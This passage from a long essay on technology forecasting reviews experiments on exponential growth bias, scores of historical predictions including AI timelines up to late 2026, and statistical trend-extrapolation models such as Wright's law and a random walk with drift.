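Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele asked such questions online on 25 and 26 March 2020, during Switzerland's first wave of COVID-19. Their participants were students at Swiss universities, mostly in fields such as law, medicine and architecture, because the researchers excluded students of mathematics, science and engineering. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* describes the scenario, in which an imaginary country has 974 cases that grow by 26% a day, or by 9% a day if the government takes measures against the disease. Students estimated,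 without a calculator, the number of cases after 30 days at each rate and the number the measures would prevent. One group of 116 saw the growth rates, and another of 111 saw the equivalent doubling times of three and eight days.

| Question | Correct answer | Median guess from growth rates | Median guess from doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, slow growth | 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
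| Cases after 30 days, fast growth | 1,000,000 | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Cases prevented by the measures | 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |

The bias clearly persists even when the question is unambiguous. With fast growth, 90% of the students who saw a growth rate guessed too low. If cases rose each day by the first day's increase, the country would have about 8,600 cases after 30 days under fast growth and 3,600 under slow growth. These students' median guesses, 15,000 and 5,000, are much nearer to these linear figures than to the true ones.

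Doubling times made the task easier because they simplified the arithmetic. Thirty days contain ten three-day doublings, which a patient person can count through. Working from the equivalent daily growth rate of 26% means raising 1.26 to the thirtieth power, which almost nobody can do in their head. Even so, 67% of the students who saw the doubling time for fast growth guessed too low, and their median guess was about two doublings short. For slow growth, only 41% guessed too low, and the median guess was slightly too high.

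These results also show that β, and so the size of the bias, depends heavily on the question. With α at 1, the median guesses from growth rates imply a β of about 0.4 for fast growth and 0.6 for slow growth, and the median guess from the three-day doubling time implies about 0.8. All three are well above the 0.2 that Wagenaar and Sagaria found typical.

The students did worst at estimating the benefit of slowing the epidemic, partly because they underestimated its growth. But among those whose answers did not match the gap between their own two case estimates, most also put the benefit below that gap. Knowing about the bias did not prevent it. At the end, 83% of one group and 91% of the other thought that most participants would guess too low.

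People in the United States made a similar mistake about real coronavirus cases that had already occurred. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers and colleagues asked participants to recall the number of cases on each of five days in March 2020. On average, participants guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so their guesses formed a nearly straight line and understated the growth by 45.7%. This is weaker evidence about forecasting because participants were recalling news reports, and because averaged guesses can look straight even if some individuals remembered a curve.

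### Falling series, logarithmic scales and clean data

Showing the inverse of a growing quantity reduces the bias considerably. Timmers and Wagenaar suggested presenting population growth as land per person, or inflation as the amount of petrol a dollar buys. They gave students in Utrecht 21 falling series, with 30 seconds for each, and asked one group to estimate the value five years later. The median student's β rose to between 0.5 and 0.65, and the best quarter were accurate. They think falling series are easier because the numbers shown have already fallen most of the way to the answer, and because guesses are limited by zero.

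Another group estimated when each series would reach a given level. They did even better, and a student who did worse than three-quarters of the group was still typically no more than two years late. This result is less encouraging for anyone who forecasts dates than it seems, because the correct answer to all 21 questions was 1980, and a student who always answered "in five years" would have had a perfect score.

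The experiment also bears on Jones's theory, because extending a falling exponential in a straight line makes it fall too fast. The students expected it to fall too slowly, so they were not simply extending it in a straight line. The advantage of falling curves was smaller in graphs. When Timmers and Wagenaar drew a rising and a falling curve that would reach the edge of the page at the same point, 27 students asked which would get there first chose the falling curve 67% of the time.

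*Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) provides the most direct comparison of how people extend linear and exponential trends. Its 521 participants extended trends in scatterplots by pointing to a position or giving a number. They extended linear trends accurately but underestimated exponential ones when the dots were scattered around the curve, so the bias cannot be explained by a general inability to extend graphs. The bias was smaller when the dots lay exactly on the curve, when the vertical axis was logarithmic and among participants who knew more mathematics. Real data on technology are scattered, like the graphs that produced the clearest bias.

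A second experiment with graphs, *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, found the same benefit from logarithmic scales. Its 122 participants each judged 20 figures about an epidemic. On ordinary scales they guessed far too low, especially when the figures showed a later stage of the epidemic. Their guesses on logarithmic scales were generally near the target, probably because these scales turn exponential curves into straight lines, which people extend well.

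*The exponential growth bias in graphs*, however, compared students of the humanities with students of formal sciences and found that logarithmic scales misled them when they had to describe a graph, while ordinary scales misled them when they had to predict what would come next. A short lesson helped, especially for the students of formal sciences. A forecaster might therefore use a logarithmic chart to make a prediction and an ordinary one to explain it.

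In *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, Lammers and colleagues used no chart, but had participants work out intermediate values before giving a figure for fifteen days ahead. This reduced the bias, and these participants also supported social distancing more strongly than a control group. The bias can thus affect both how people expect a quantity to grow and what they want done about it.

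### Savings, debts and overconfidence

Researchers have also tested people outside medicine, on retirement saving, where participants have a personal reason to get the sum right. In *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants expected an account to grow linearly over 40 years. At 7% a year, 1,000 dollars becomes about 15,000 dollars in that time, whereas adding the first year's interest 40 times gives 3,800 dollars.

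In a 2009 study of household finances, the economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman found that people who underestimate exponential growth more strongly borrow more, save less and prefer shorter-term loans and investments. This correlation doesn't prove that the bias caused the debts, but it suggests that the laboratory task measures a tendency people also show in their own finances.

The bias still shows up in people's finances even though banks and websites offer plenty of tools that would do the calculation. One explanation is that people don't realise they need help. Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff reported in 2017 that participants overestimated their ability to answer questions about exponential growth, with or without a spreadsheet.

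Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in a paper also called *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, separated arithmetic errors from errors of understanding. They gave business students 14 questions about household finance, first without a calculator and then with one. After each answer in the first round, students stated the probability that it was within 10% of the correct value and how much of a possible 15 euros they would give up for the calculator. They earned money both for accurate answers and for honest probabilities. The easiest questions involved the future value of one investment, and the hardest involved several payments that each grew for a different length of time.

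The students were strongly overconfident in their unaided answers. On average, they offered more for the calculator than it gained them, sometimes far more, and their offers were only weakly related to how much it helped. They wanted it most when a question felt difficult, but a calculator is little help to someone who does not know which formula to enter. Cordes and colleagues also cite earlier work by two of them in which a calculator made some answers worse, because people trusted a wrong formula over common sense.

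### From students to technology forecasters

Most of these participants were students or members of the public guessing without aids. The size of their error in a technology forecast would depend on the forecast's length. In the Swiss experiment, fast growth multiplied the cases about a thousandfold, as much as a computer's power would grow in 20 years if it doubled every two years. The median guess from growth rates matched the level the computer would reach after eight years, and the median guess from doubling times matched the level after 16. Slow growth multiplied the cases by 13, equivalent to a little over seven years of doubling every two years, and the median guess from doubling times was about right. Intuition seems to work tolerably for forecasts of a few years if people think in doublings, but badly for forecasts of several decades.

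Professional forecasters can use a spreadsheet and a logarithmic chart to remove the arithmetical part of the error. Expertise alone may protect them less. According to Timmers and Wagenaar, experience mainly raised α in the 1975 experiment, so experienced people chose larger numbers without becoming more sensitive to the growth rate. Mathematical knowledge helped in the scatterplot experiment, but *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* cites studies that found the bias even among people with advanced mathematical education.

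Forecasters can also make errors of understanding that a spreadsheet won't correct. Suppose that spending on computers doubles every year while the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years. Total computing power then grows 2.83-fold a year and 181-fold in five years. A forecaster who adds the two growth rates, 100% and 41%, gets a factor of 2.41 a year and only 82-fold growth in five years, even though the spreadsheet's arithmetic is correct. None of these experiments measured how often technology forecasters make such mistakes.

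The larger difference is that the Swiss students knew the growth rate for all 30 days because the experimenters had fixed it, whereas nobody can fix the growth rate of a technology. Expecting less than exponential growth is therefore a bias only if the growth continues, and is good judgement if it stops. On the earlier S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000, for example, a forecaster who guessed 900 for year 30 would have been almost exactly right. The same guess would have failed Wagenaar and Sagaria's test, because the matching exponential is about nine times higher.

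A low forecast from an expert therefore does not establish exponential growth bias. Forecasters who projected flat growth in solar power, or who misread the growth of AI benchmark scores, may have misunderstood compounding, or they may have understood it and wrongly expected it to end. Their stated assumptions can help show which. A forecaster who assumes a constant growth rate but reports too small a total has made the error these experiments measure. If the forecaster instead assumes a falling growth rate, that is a prediction about the technology.

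## The historical record of dated predictions

Researchers who checked old forecasts have not found that most new technologies arrived before their forecast dates, as they would have if professional forecasters misjudged compounding as badly as the students in the experiments did. In several of the larger collections, fewer than half of the predicted events happened on time. The forecasters did best in computing, where growth was fastest.

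### A hundred forecasts for the year 2000

The most famous collection of dated predictions is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, which lists a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, checked the list with a panel of eight experts. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes the scoring. Each judge rated every forecast from 1 to 5, where a 1 or 2 meant that the innovation had arrived, a 3 that it might still come, and a 4 or 5 that the forecast was wrong or absurd. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% passed. This rule is strict, because a forecast fails with an average of 2.125 if seven judges give it a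 2 and the eighth gives it a 3.

Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that a responsible person could argue that each innovation was very likely, and that they would probably agree in 90 to 95% of cases. A second list in the book counts against a milder reading that Muehlhauser considered, in which they thought each innovation merely likely. It contains 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have bet at odds of up to five to one, equivalent to a probability of 83%, so they must have thought the main hundred even more likely. Muehlhauser concludes that the two men were hugely overconfident, though he adds that many items are too vague to judge well. The judges disagreed most about items such as new techniques for keeping fit.

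About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, while every other field scored below about 50%. The judges gave their best marks to cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and lasers. They gave their worst to human hibernation, digging with nuclear explosives and cheap defence against ballistic missiles. Albright argues that forecasts in computing and communication did better because the technology was already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so a forecaster could extend the trend.

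The economist John Kay had reached a similar view before the deadline. In *The future is not what it used to be*, Kay (1998) argued that someone who in 1966 projected the recent pace of change in materials, transport, medicines and ways of life would have expected far more than happened. Only in electronics would the projection have been too low. This is compatible with Albright's 80%, because Albright scored only whether each innovation had arrived by 2000. A forecast counted as correct whether the innovation arrived in 1975 or 1999, and whether it spread to thousands of people or billions, so his method could detect forecasters who expected too much but not those who expected too little.

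### Method, time span and scoring rules

Researchers at the Tauri Group, a consultancy working for the US Department of Defense, tested whether nine attributes of about 300 technology forecasts affected their accuracy (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*). The attributes included the type of technology, the kind of publication and the country of origin, but only the method and the time span made a statistically significant difference. Shorter forecasts were more accurate than longer ones, and quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. However, the events that experts predicted were the most likely to happen at some point. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods are best for predicting when. On this evidence, experts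 who agree that machines will one day outdo people deserve more trust on that point than on the date.

The group then enlarged the sample, extracting 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and checking 1,055 of them against later events, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Six of the eight forecasting methods did better than a theoretical random guess, but the researchers could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would succeed.

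A later study, Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), covered only forecasts made ten or more years ahead, which are the most similar to forecasts of a singularity. Mullins collected 769 forecasts about technology and other subjects, such as population and energy, from 16 documents and verified the outcomes of 435. A forecast counted as correct if the event happened within 30% of the predicted time span, so a prediction made in 1990 for 2000 was correct if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Forecasts based on trends again did better than expert opinion.

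Mullins also found that forecasts of more than twenty years were no less accurate than ten-year ones. The scoring rule may explain part of this result. It allows a six-year window for a ten-year forecast and an 18-year window for a thirty-year forecast, so the longer forecast can miss by three times as much and still count as correct.

Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins's study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and was disappointed by how little he could learn from it. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), he complains that old forecasters seldom stated how confident they were, and that the random guesses used for comparison are unconvincing. Vague wording also makes some forecasts hard to judge. In 1964, forecasters expected a central data store "with wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. Whether they were right depends on whether "wide access" means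 thousands, millions or billions of users.

Two other collections of forecasts had very different hit rates. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions with what followed and found that less than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise helped only slightly, and expertise in the particular subject did not help at all. Kott reports in *War on the Rocks* that forecasts of military technology made 20 to 30 years ahead were right about 70 to 80% of the time. Weapons may be easier to forecast. Kott shows that the performance of direct-fire weapons, on a composite measure, has improved regularly for 700 years, which gives forecasters a long trend to extend. Neither figure accounts for how bold the forecasts were, which also affects the hit rate.

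### Kurzweil's 86%

Published estimates of Kurzweil's accuracy range from 7% to 86%. The high figure is Kurzweil's own. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis repeated it in an article, saying that of 147 predictions since the 1990s, 115 were correct and 12 more were "essentially correct", meaning a year or two off. Diamandis cited a Wikipedia page listing the predictions. The programmer Dan Luu checked the version of that page that was online when the article appeared and found that 7% of the predictions were accurate.

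Near misses explain very little of this gap, because Kurzweil's figure is still 78% without the 12 of them. Most of the gap must come from how strictly each grader read the predictions, and perhaps from differences between the lists. A grader who asks whether the world moved in the predicted direction will pass many forecasts whose specific claims did not come true by the stated year.

Luu's account of one forecast shows how far the two standards can diverge. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and that within ten years it would add more than a year every year, so people would gain life expectancy faster than they aged. Luu puts the actual gain at the time at about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with much of the worldwide gain coming from poorer countries catching up. Life expectancy kept rising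 for a while, so the direction was right, but the predicted event did not happen. In 2016 Kurzweil expected it by 2029, 18 years after his original deadline.

Luu had no stake in the result, which makes his figure more credible than Kurzweil's own, but it is still one person's strict reading. He graded other well-known futurists listed on Wikipedia in the same way. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%, while several others' predictions were too vague or too far ahead to score.

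For comparison, Luu added some forecasters he remembered as good. The engineer Steve Yegge scored 50% and the economist Bryan Caplan 100%. Luu acknowledges that choosing them from memory may have biased the comparison. Caplan's perfect score comes mainly from cautious predictions and from betting against other people's rash ones. Luu thinks the accurate forecasters knew their subjects deeply and learned from their mistakes, whereas the futurists applied one big idea, such as exponential growth, to everything.

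### Famous denials and forgotten promises

Anyone can make the record look good or bad by choosing examples, and Muehlhauser notes that people on both sides do so. Those who expect fast change like to quote experts who denied that something was possible, such as the scientists who dismissed heavier-than-air flight or atomic energy. They also quote the Boeing engineer who said that nobody would ever build a bigger plane than the 247, which held ten people. People remember these denials because the aircraft and power stations that proved them wrong are still in use.

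When someone correctly predicts that a technology won't arrive, no event follows to remind people of the prediction. Nobody tells stories about the doctor who doubted in 1967 that people would be hibernating by 2000. Few people now recall the failed promises either, such as undersea colonies, cheap fusion power and supersonic flights for ordinary travellers. A contributor to the online discussion *Futurism's Track Record* adds airships, which writers once expected to capture cities and sink navies.

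Successful predictions are just as easy to select. Another contributor to the discussion praises a 1946 science-fiction story by Murray Leinster that described networked home computers and something like a search engine. Others reply that magazines of the time printed so many stories that a reader can find a match for almost any later invention.

A fair count would include both denials and promises, whether or not they came true. Wise came closest, because his collection included predictions that things would stay the same. These were not significantly more or less accurate than predictions of change. The many stories about foolish sceptics are therefore poor evidence that sceptics are usually wrong.

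Muehlhauser, who had read many old predictions, opened the online discussion by saying that educated opinion badly underestimates what will become technically possible. He thinks futurists judge possibility much better but often expect things too early, and that nobody is good at foreseeing the social effects. He offers this only as an impression, but it fits Fye and colleagues' finding that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen than when.

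### Amara's law

According to Amara's law, named after the futurist Roy Amara, people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Applied to dates, this would mean that short-range forecasts are mostly too early and long-range forecasts mostly too late. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. This result could still be consistent with the law, because early errors at short range and late errors at long range could cancel out. But Mullins found the same balance when looking only at forecasts of ten years or more, which should mostly be too late under the law.

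Mullins measured errors in timing by subtracting the forecast date from the date of the event, so he could include only events that had happened. A predicted technology that never arrives drops out of the calculation, even though the forecaster was too optimistic. More than half of the innovations on Albright's list had not arrived in time. Including such cases would shift the balance of long-range forecasts towards being too early, contrary to Amara's law. By Kay's account, people underestimated the long run only in electronics.

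Amara's law, though, is about a technology's effects, which can be smaller than people expected even when the technology arrives on time. Wise found that predictions of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself. The website Boys Who Cried AI collects recent examples about AI in its *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions*. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States has since grown. In May 2026 Altman said that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then. He thought he and his colleagues had been roughly right about the technology but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. Both men overestimated the short-run effects, which is consistent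 with Amara's law, but the law's claim that people underestimate long-run effects will take longer to test.

### Dated claims about AI since 1958

Most of the claims in this table are also in the archive.

| Year | Forecaster | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Herbert Simon and Allen Newell | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, 29 years late |
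| 1965 | Herbert Simon | Machines will be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years | They could not in 1985 |
| 1965 | Irving John Good | An ultraintelligent machine will more probably than not exist before the century ends | None existed |
| 1967 | Marvin Minsky | Researchers will substantially solve the problem of AI within a generation | They had not by 1997 |
| 1970 | Marvin Minsky | A machine will have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years | None had by 1978 |
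| 1988 | Hans Moravec | Computers will have humanlike abilities by around 2010 | They did not |
| 1993 | Vernor Vinge | People will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years | They had not created it by 2023 |
| 1999 | Ray Kurzweil | By 2019 a thousand-dollar computer will match the brain, and computers will routinely pass the Turing test | No computer routinely passed the test in 2019 |
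| 2005 | Ray Kurzweil | AI will reach human level around 2029 | Open |

Simon, Newell and Minsky all won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Moravec was a prominent roboticist. Every settled date in the table was too early. This is weaker evidence of a consistent error than it looks, because until a machine of the predicted kind exists, a date can only be shown to be too early. The early claims were also not independent. Simon, Newell and Minsky worked in the same young field and shared its confidence in programs that manipulate symbols, so their misses partly reflect a single mistake.

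Some of the claims also deserve more credit than they get in the archive. Good said only "more probable than not", which left a large chance of being wrong even if his judgement was sound. Vinge's thirty years ran out in 2023, but his outer limit of 2030 has not passed. Simon and Newell were right that a computer would win the chess title, though it took almost four times as long as they expected.

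Moravec's failed prediction is the most useful one for judging trend extrapolation. According to the archive, computer hardware improved as he had projected, but humanlike ability did not follow. His mistake was assuming that enough computing power would lead to intelligence.

Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) explains when this kind of argument can work. It distinguishes progress through steady work, which people forecast fairly well, from progress that needs a new insight, which they forecast badly. A date calculated from hardware is sound only if the forecaster can show that no new insight is needed, and Armstrong and Sotala found that many forecasters skipped that step. Their example of an insight that nobody could date was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers from 1859. They suggested taking the problem's age as a hint that it was probably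 not about to be solved. Fourteen years later, in November 2026, mathematicians had a proof, produced with AI.

### Ninety-five predictions of human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala also provide the largest early count of dated AI predictions. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute had searched the literature since 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level intelligence. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the named year if the forecaster gave it a 50% probability. He did not adjust the dates of predictions about slightly weaker or much stronger AI. He had to judge whether phrases such as "during this century" meant a range or a deadline.

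The two authors expected the predictions to be poor. Research on expertise suggests that people judge well when they can repeat a task, break it into parts and quickly learn whether they were right. Nobody had built a human-level AI, so forecasters had received no feedback.

The data seemed to confirm this. Experts' dates were commonly fifty years apart. Of the 62 predictions by experts, 21 (34%) named a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) by journalists, writers and other non-experts. This is the origin of the often repeated finding that human-level AI is always about twenty years away. One popular explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to make a forecaster's work seem important, but too far off for the forecast to be refuted during the forecaster's career. Armstrong and Sotala regard the cluster among experts as only weak evidence that experts prefer such dates.

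They were more troubled by how closely the experts' predictions resembled those of non-experts, and how closely both resembled 15 predictions that had already failed. They concluded that expertise made no visible difference and that everyone should greatly widen the range of dates they consider possible. The failed predictions are weaker evidence for this than the general disagreement is. There were only 15, and a prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date had already passed, which excluded most predictions that were recent or gave distant dates. A forecaster who always says "twenty years" will also be right once, twenty years before the event, and the distribution of dates cannot show whether that time has come.

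Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes–Garreau law, according to which people predict that a wonderful technology will arrive just in time to save them from death. Pattie Maes of MIT noticed in 1993 that colleagues who expected to copy their minds into computers tended to predict it would happen when they were about seventy. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, later named the law after her and the author Joel Garreau.

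For 55 of the predictions, Armstrong and Sotala could estimate how long the forecaster would live. Of the predicted dates, 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before the expected death to thirty years after it, about 18% would have fallen within five years of it by chance. The data therefore do not support the law in its strict form, but they are less informative about the looser suspicion that forecasters prefer dates they will live to see.

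### Who gets into the sample

AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) raises several objections to drawing conclusions from such a collection. The most direct is that Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts contained errors, which left in doubt their finding that the two groups gave similar answers. Even if the finding was correct, it would not show that experts know nothing, because journalists may have repeated what experts told them.

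How people enter the sample matters more. Someone who thinks human-level AI is centuries away is less likely to make a career of AI, so the experts on record are optimists to begin with. AI Impacts guesses that this makes their median date about two decades earlier. People who expect AI soon also have more reason to announce it, and editors have more reason to print it, which may make the dates a few years earlier still. Surveys that ask a whole group the same question avoid the second problem but not the first.

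The predictions may not concern the same event. When an interviewer asked several researchers about AI "roughly as good as humans", Pei Wang took this to mean a machine that processes information on the same principles as people, even if it behaves differently. Nils Nilsson replaced the question with one about when AI would do about 80% of human jobs as well as people do. Some forecasters also give the year by which they think AI is more likely than not to exist, while others give the year by which they feel almost sure it will. Part of the fifty-year disagreement may therefore come from forecasters answering different questions.

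AI Impacts still thought the predictions might be fairly informative as a group, which was reasonable in 2015. Individual dates were unreliable, but the biases it considered substantial all shifted them in the same direction, so a reader could correct for them. The size of that correction was a guess, though, and progress since then has made a correction of several decades look too large.

### Dates in late 2026

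Shane Legg's forecast is the best test of whether a predicted date can mean more than "always twenty years away". In 2009, before he co-founded DeepMind, Legg expected human-level AI between 2025 and 2028, with a 90% chance that it would come between 2018 and 2036. Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009) recorded these figures. The expected dates were 16 to 19 years ahead, within the usual cluster, but Legg did not push them back as the years passed. He left his forecast unchanged at the end of 2011, and International Business Times UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* (2023) reports that he still gave a 50% chance by 2028. In September 2026 he was "comfortable" with the same figure, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

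Legg became slightly more optimistic on 25 November. According to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026), he now puts the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 above 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. His central date has therefore moved by about a year over 17 years.

Legg may have changed the event he is forecasting more than he has changed the date. He now distinguishes minimal artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do the mental tasks that most people typically do, from full AGI, which also matches exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, which would be between about 2031 and 2034. If "human-level" in 2009 meant full AGI, his forecast has slipped by several years. He also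 made an interim forecast at the end of 2011, expecting an impressive early system within eight years that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. No single system clearly combined all of these by the end of 2019.

Legg's forecast also shows that people can score a range of dates unfairly. Boys Who Cried AI lists it as incorrect because 2018 passed without human-level AI, but Legg had mentioned 2018 as an early possibility and named 2025 as the most likely year. By this rule, a forecast that honestly gave a range of dates would count as a failure if human-level AI had not arrived by the earliest one.

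Demis Hassabis has changed his mind much faster. In 2024 he expected AGI in five to ten years, and he gave the same answer in December 2025, so his predicted date moved later as time passed. By May 2026 he was saying around 2030, and in October he said two to three years, or 2028 to 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). The middle of his range moved about four years earlier in under a year. He attributes part of his confidence to AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own. He has also acknowledged using urgent language partly to get the attention of governments and economists, so his public dates may be a little earlier than his private ones.

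Hassabis sets a high standard for AGI. His proposed test, described in Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. This is close to what Legg calls full AGI. Hassabis and Legg co-founded the same company and see much of the same evidence, but the dates they have recently given for a similar event differ by two to six years.

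Others go further and give dates for superintelligence, meaning machines far better than people across most intellectual work. After the Riemann proof, Meta's AI chief Alexandr Wang said he expected superintelligence in 2027, according to The News International's *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (2026). Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, said in October that it could be 12 to 18 months away. NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away* also reports his view that AI is already superintelligent in many ways in mathematics but still weak in parts of common sense.

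Elon Musk's predicted dates have also slipped. In 2020 he expected AI to be vastly smarter than humans within five years. In 2024 he expected it to surpass all humans combined by 2029, and in 2026 he moved that date to 2031. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI 2027 scenario, moved his date back to around 2030 when his group revised its timeline at the end of December 2025. According to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns*, he said that progress had been somewhat slower than the scenario described.

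The clearest dissent comes from Marcus (2026). In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, published in June, Marcus compared Hassabis's new date with the one he had given in January and agreed with Hassabis's January view that systems were nowhere near the creativity of Einstein or Picasso. Marcus predicts no AGI this decade. AI has since solved famous mathematical problems, which makes his position harder to defend, although Hassabis's January definition also required new theories, new styles of art and physical skill.

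These late-2026 dates have the selection problems that AI Impacts described, since most come from people who build AI and chose to speak. Some are easier to check than Simon's and Minsky's predictions because they come with a way to judge whether they came true. Legg proposes testing a system on a large set of ordinary mental tasks, then giving teams full access to it for months to look for anything a typical person can do that it cannot. In September he said it was premature to declare AGI, although executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had already done so.

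## Statistical tests of trend extrapolation

Few old forecasts by people are precise enough to score. Formulas are easier to test because researchers can apply them to past data, a method called hindcasting that Roodman used on his growth model. A researcher might fit a rule to solar panel prices up to 1985, forecast the price in every later year and record the errors, then repeat this with prices up to 1986, and so on. Thirty years of prices yield about 300 forecasts if the rule is fitted each time to the six most recent years of data. Because these forecasts overlap, they provide much less evidence than 300 independent ones would.

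### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law began as an observation about transistors, but researchers now apply the name to any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

cost = c₀·e^(−mt)

Here t is time in years and m is the rate of decline. The other well-known rule comes from Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of aircraft in 1936. Wright's law relates cost to X, the total number of units that manufacturers have ever made:

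cost = c₁·X^(−w)

Each doubling of X lowers the cost by the same percentage, about a fifth if w is one third. Moore's law implies that costs fall over time whatever anyone does, but Wright's law implies that they fall as production accumulates, so a government can make a technology cheaper sooner by paying for early purchases.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested Moore's law, Wright's law and four other rules on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A more complicated rule that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

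The two laws perform alike because production of most of these technologies grew roughly exponentially. If cumulative production X grows as e^(gt), Wright's law becomes Moore's law with m = w·g. If w is one third and g is 0.30, costs fall at a rate of 0.10 a year under either law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law's forecast is wrong, the other's is usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. Researchers therefore cannot tell from these data whether time or production drives progress, which matters when spending on a technology suddenly surges or stops.

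Differences in accuracy between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between forecasting rules. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

### A random walk with drift

A forecast also needs an error range. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived one by treating the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

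y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock with a typical size of K. In this model, costs do not return to their old path after a shock, so an unexpectedly cheap year lowers the forecast for every later year.

To forecast τ years ahead, the researcher adds τ times the estimated drift to the latest value of y. If the estimate of the drift comes from m yearly changes, the standard error of the forecast is approximately

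K·√(τ + τ²/m)

The first term under the root comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast is made. The second comes from error in the estimated drift, and it becomes larger than the first once the forecast horizon is longer than the period the data cover.

Solar panels cost 82 cents per watt of capacity in 2013. Over the 33 yearly changes up to then, the natural logarithm of the price fell by an average of 0.10 a year, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The central forecast for 2023 is therefore 0.82·e^(−1) dollars, or 30 cents. The standard error of the forecast logarithm is 0.15·√(10 + 100/33), or 0.54, so two standard errors correspond to a factor of 2.95 in price. Dividing and multiplying the central forecast by that factor gives a 95% range of 10 to 89 cents.

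This range is too narrow because real shocks are correlated, so a year of unusually fast decline tends to be followed by another. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this correlation and set it at the value that best matched the forecast errors across all their technologies. The table shows the results of both versions for solar panels, in dollars per watt.

| Year | Central forecast | 95% range, independent shocks | 95% range, linked shocks |
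|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.74 | 0.55–1.01 | 0.55–1.01 |
| 2018 | 0.50 | 0.24–1.02 | 0.19–1.28 |
| 2023 | 0.30 | 0.10–0.89 | 0.07–1.29 |
| 2030 | 0.15 | 0.03–0.69 | 0.02–1.18 |

The chance that panels will cost more in 2030 than they did in 2013 is 5% if shocks are linked and about 1% if they are independent.

Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies with 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based on only six years of data. When the model allowed shocks in successive years to be correlated, the errors grew with the forecast span much as the formula predicted. Forecasts of more than 11 years showed some evidence of bias, with costs falling slightly more slowly than the trend implied. Extending a straight line on a logarithmic chart therefore did not generally underestimate progress.

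The test's selection of technologies favors extrapolation. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose full records showed no significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known which technologies to leave out. Farmer and Lafond report that their basic results barely changed when they varied the selection, but they were still testing technologies that they already knew had improved.

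### Solar power and the energy models

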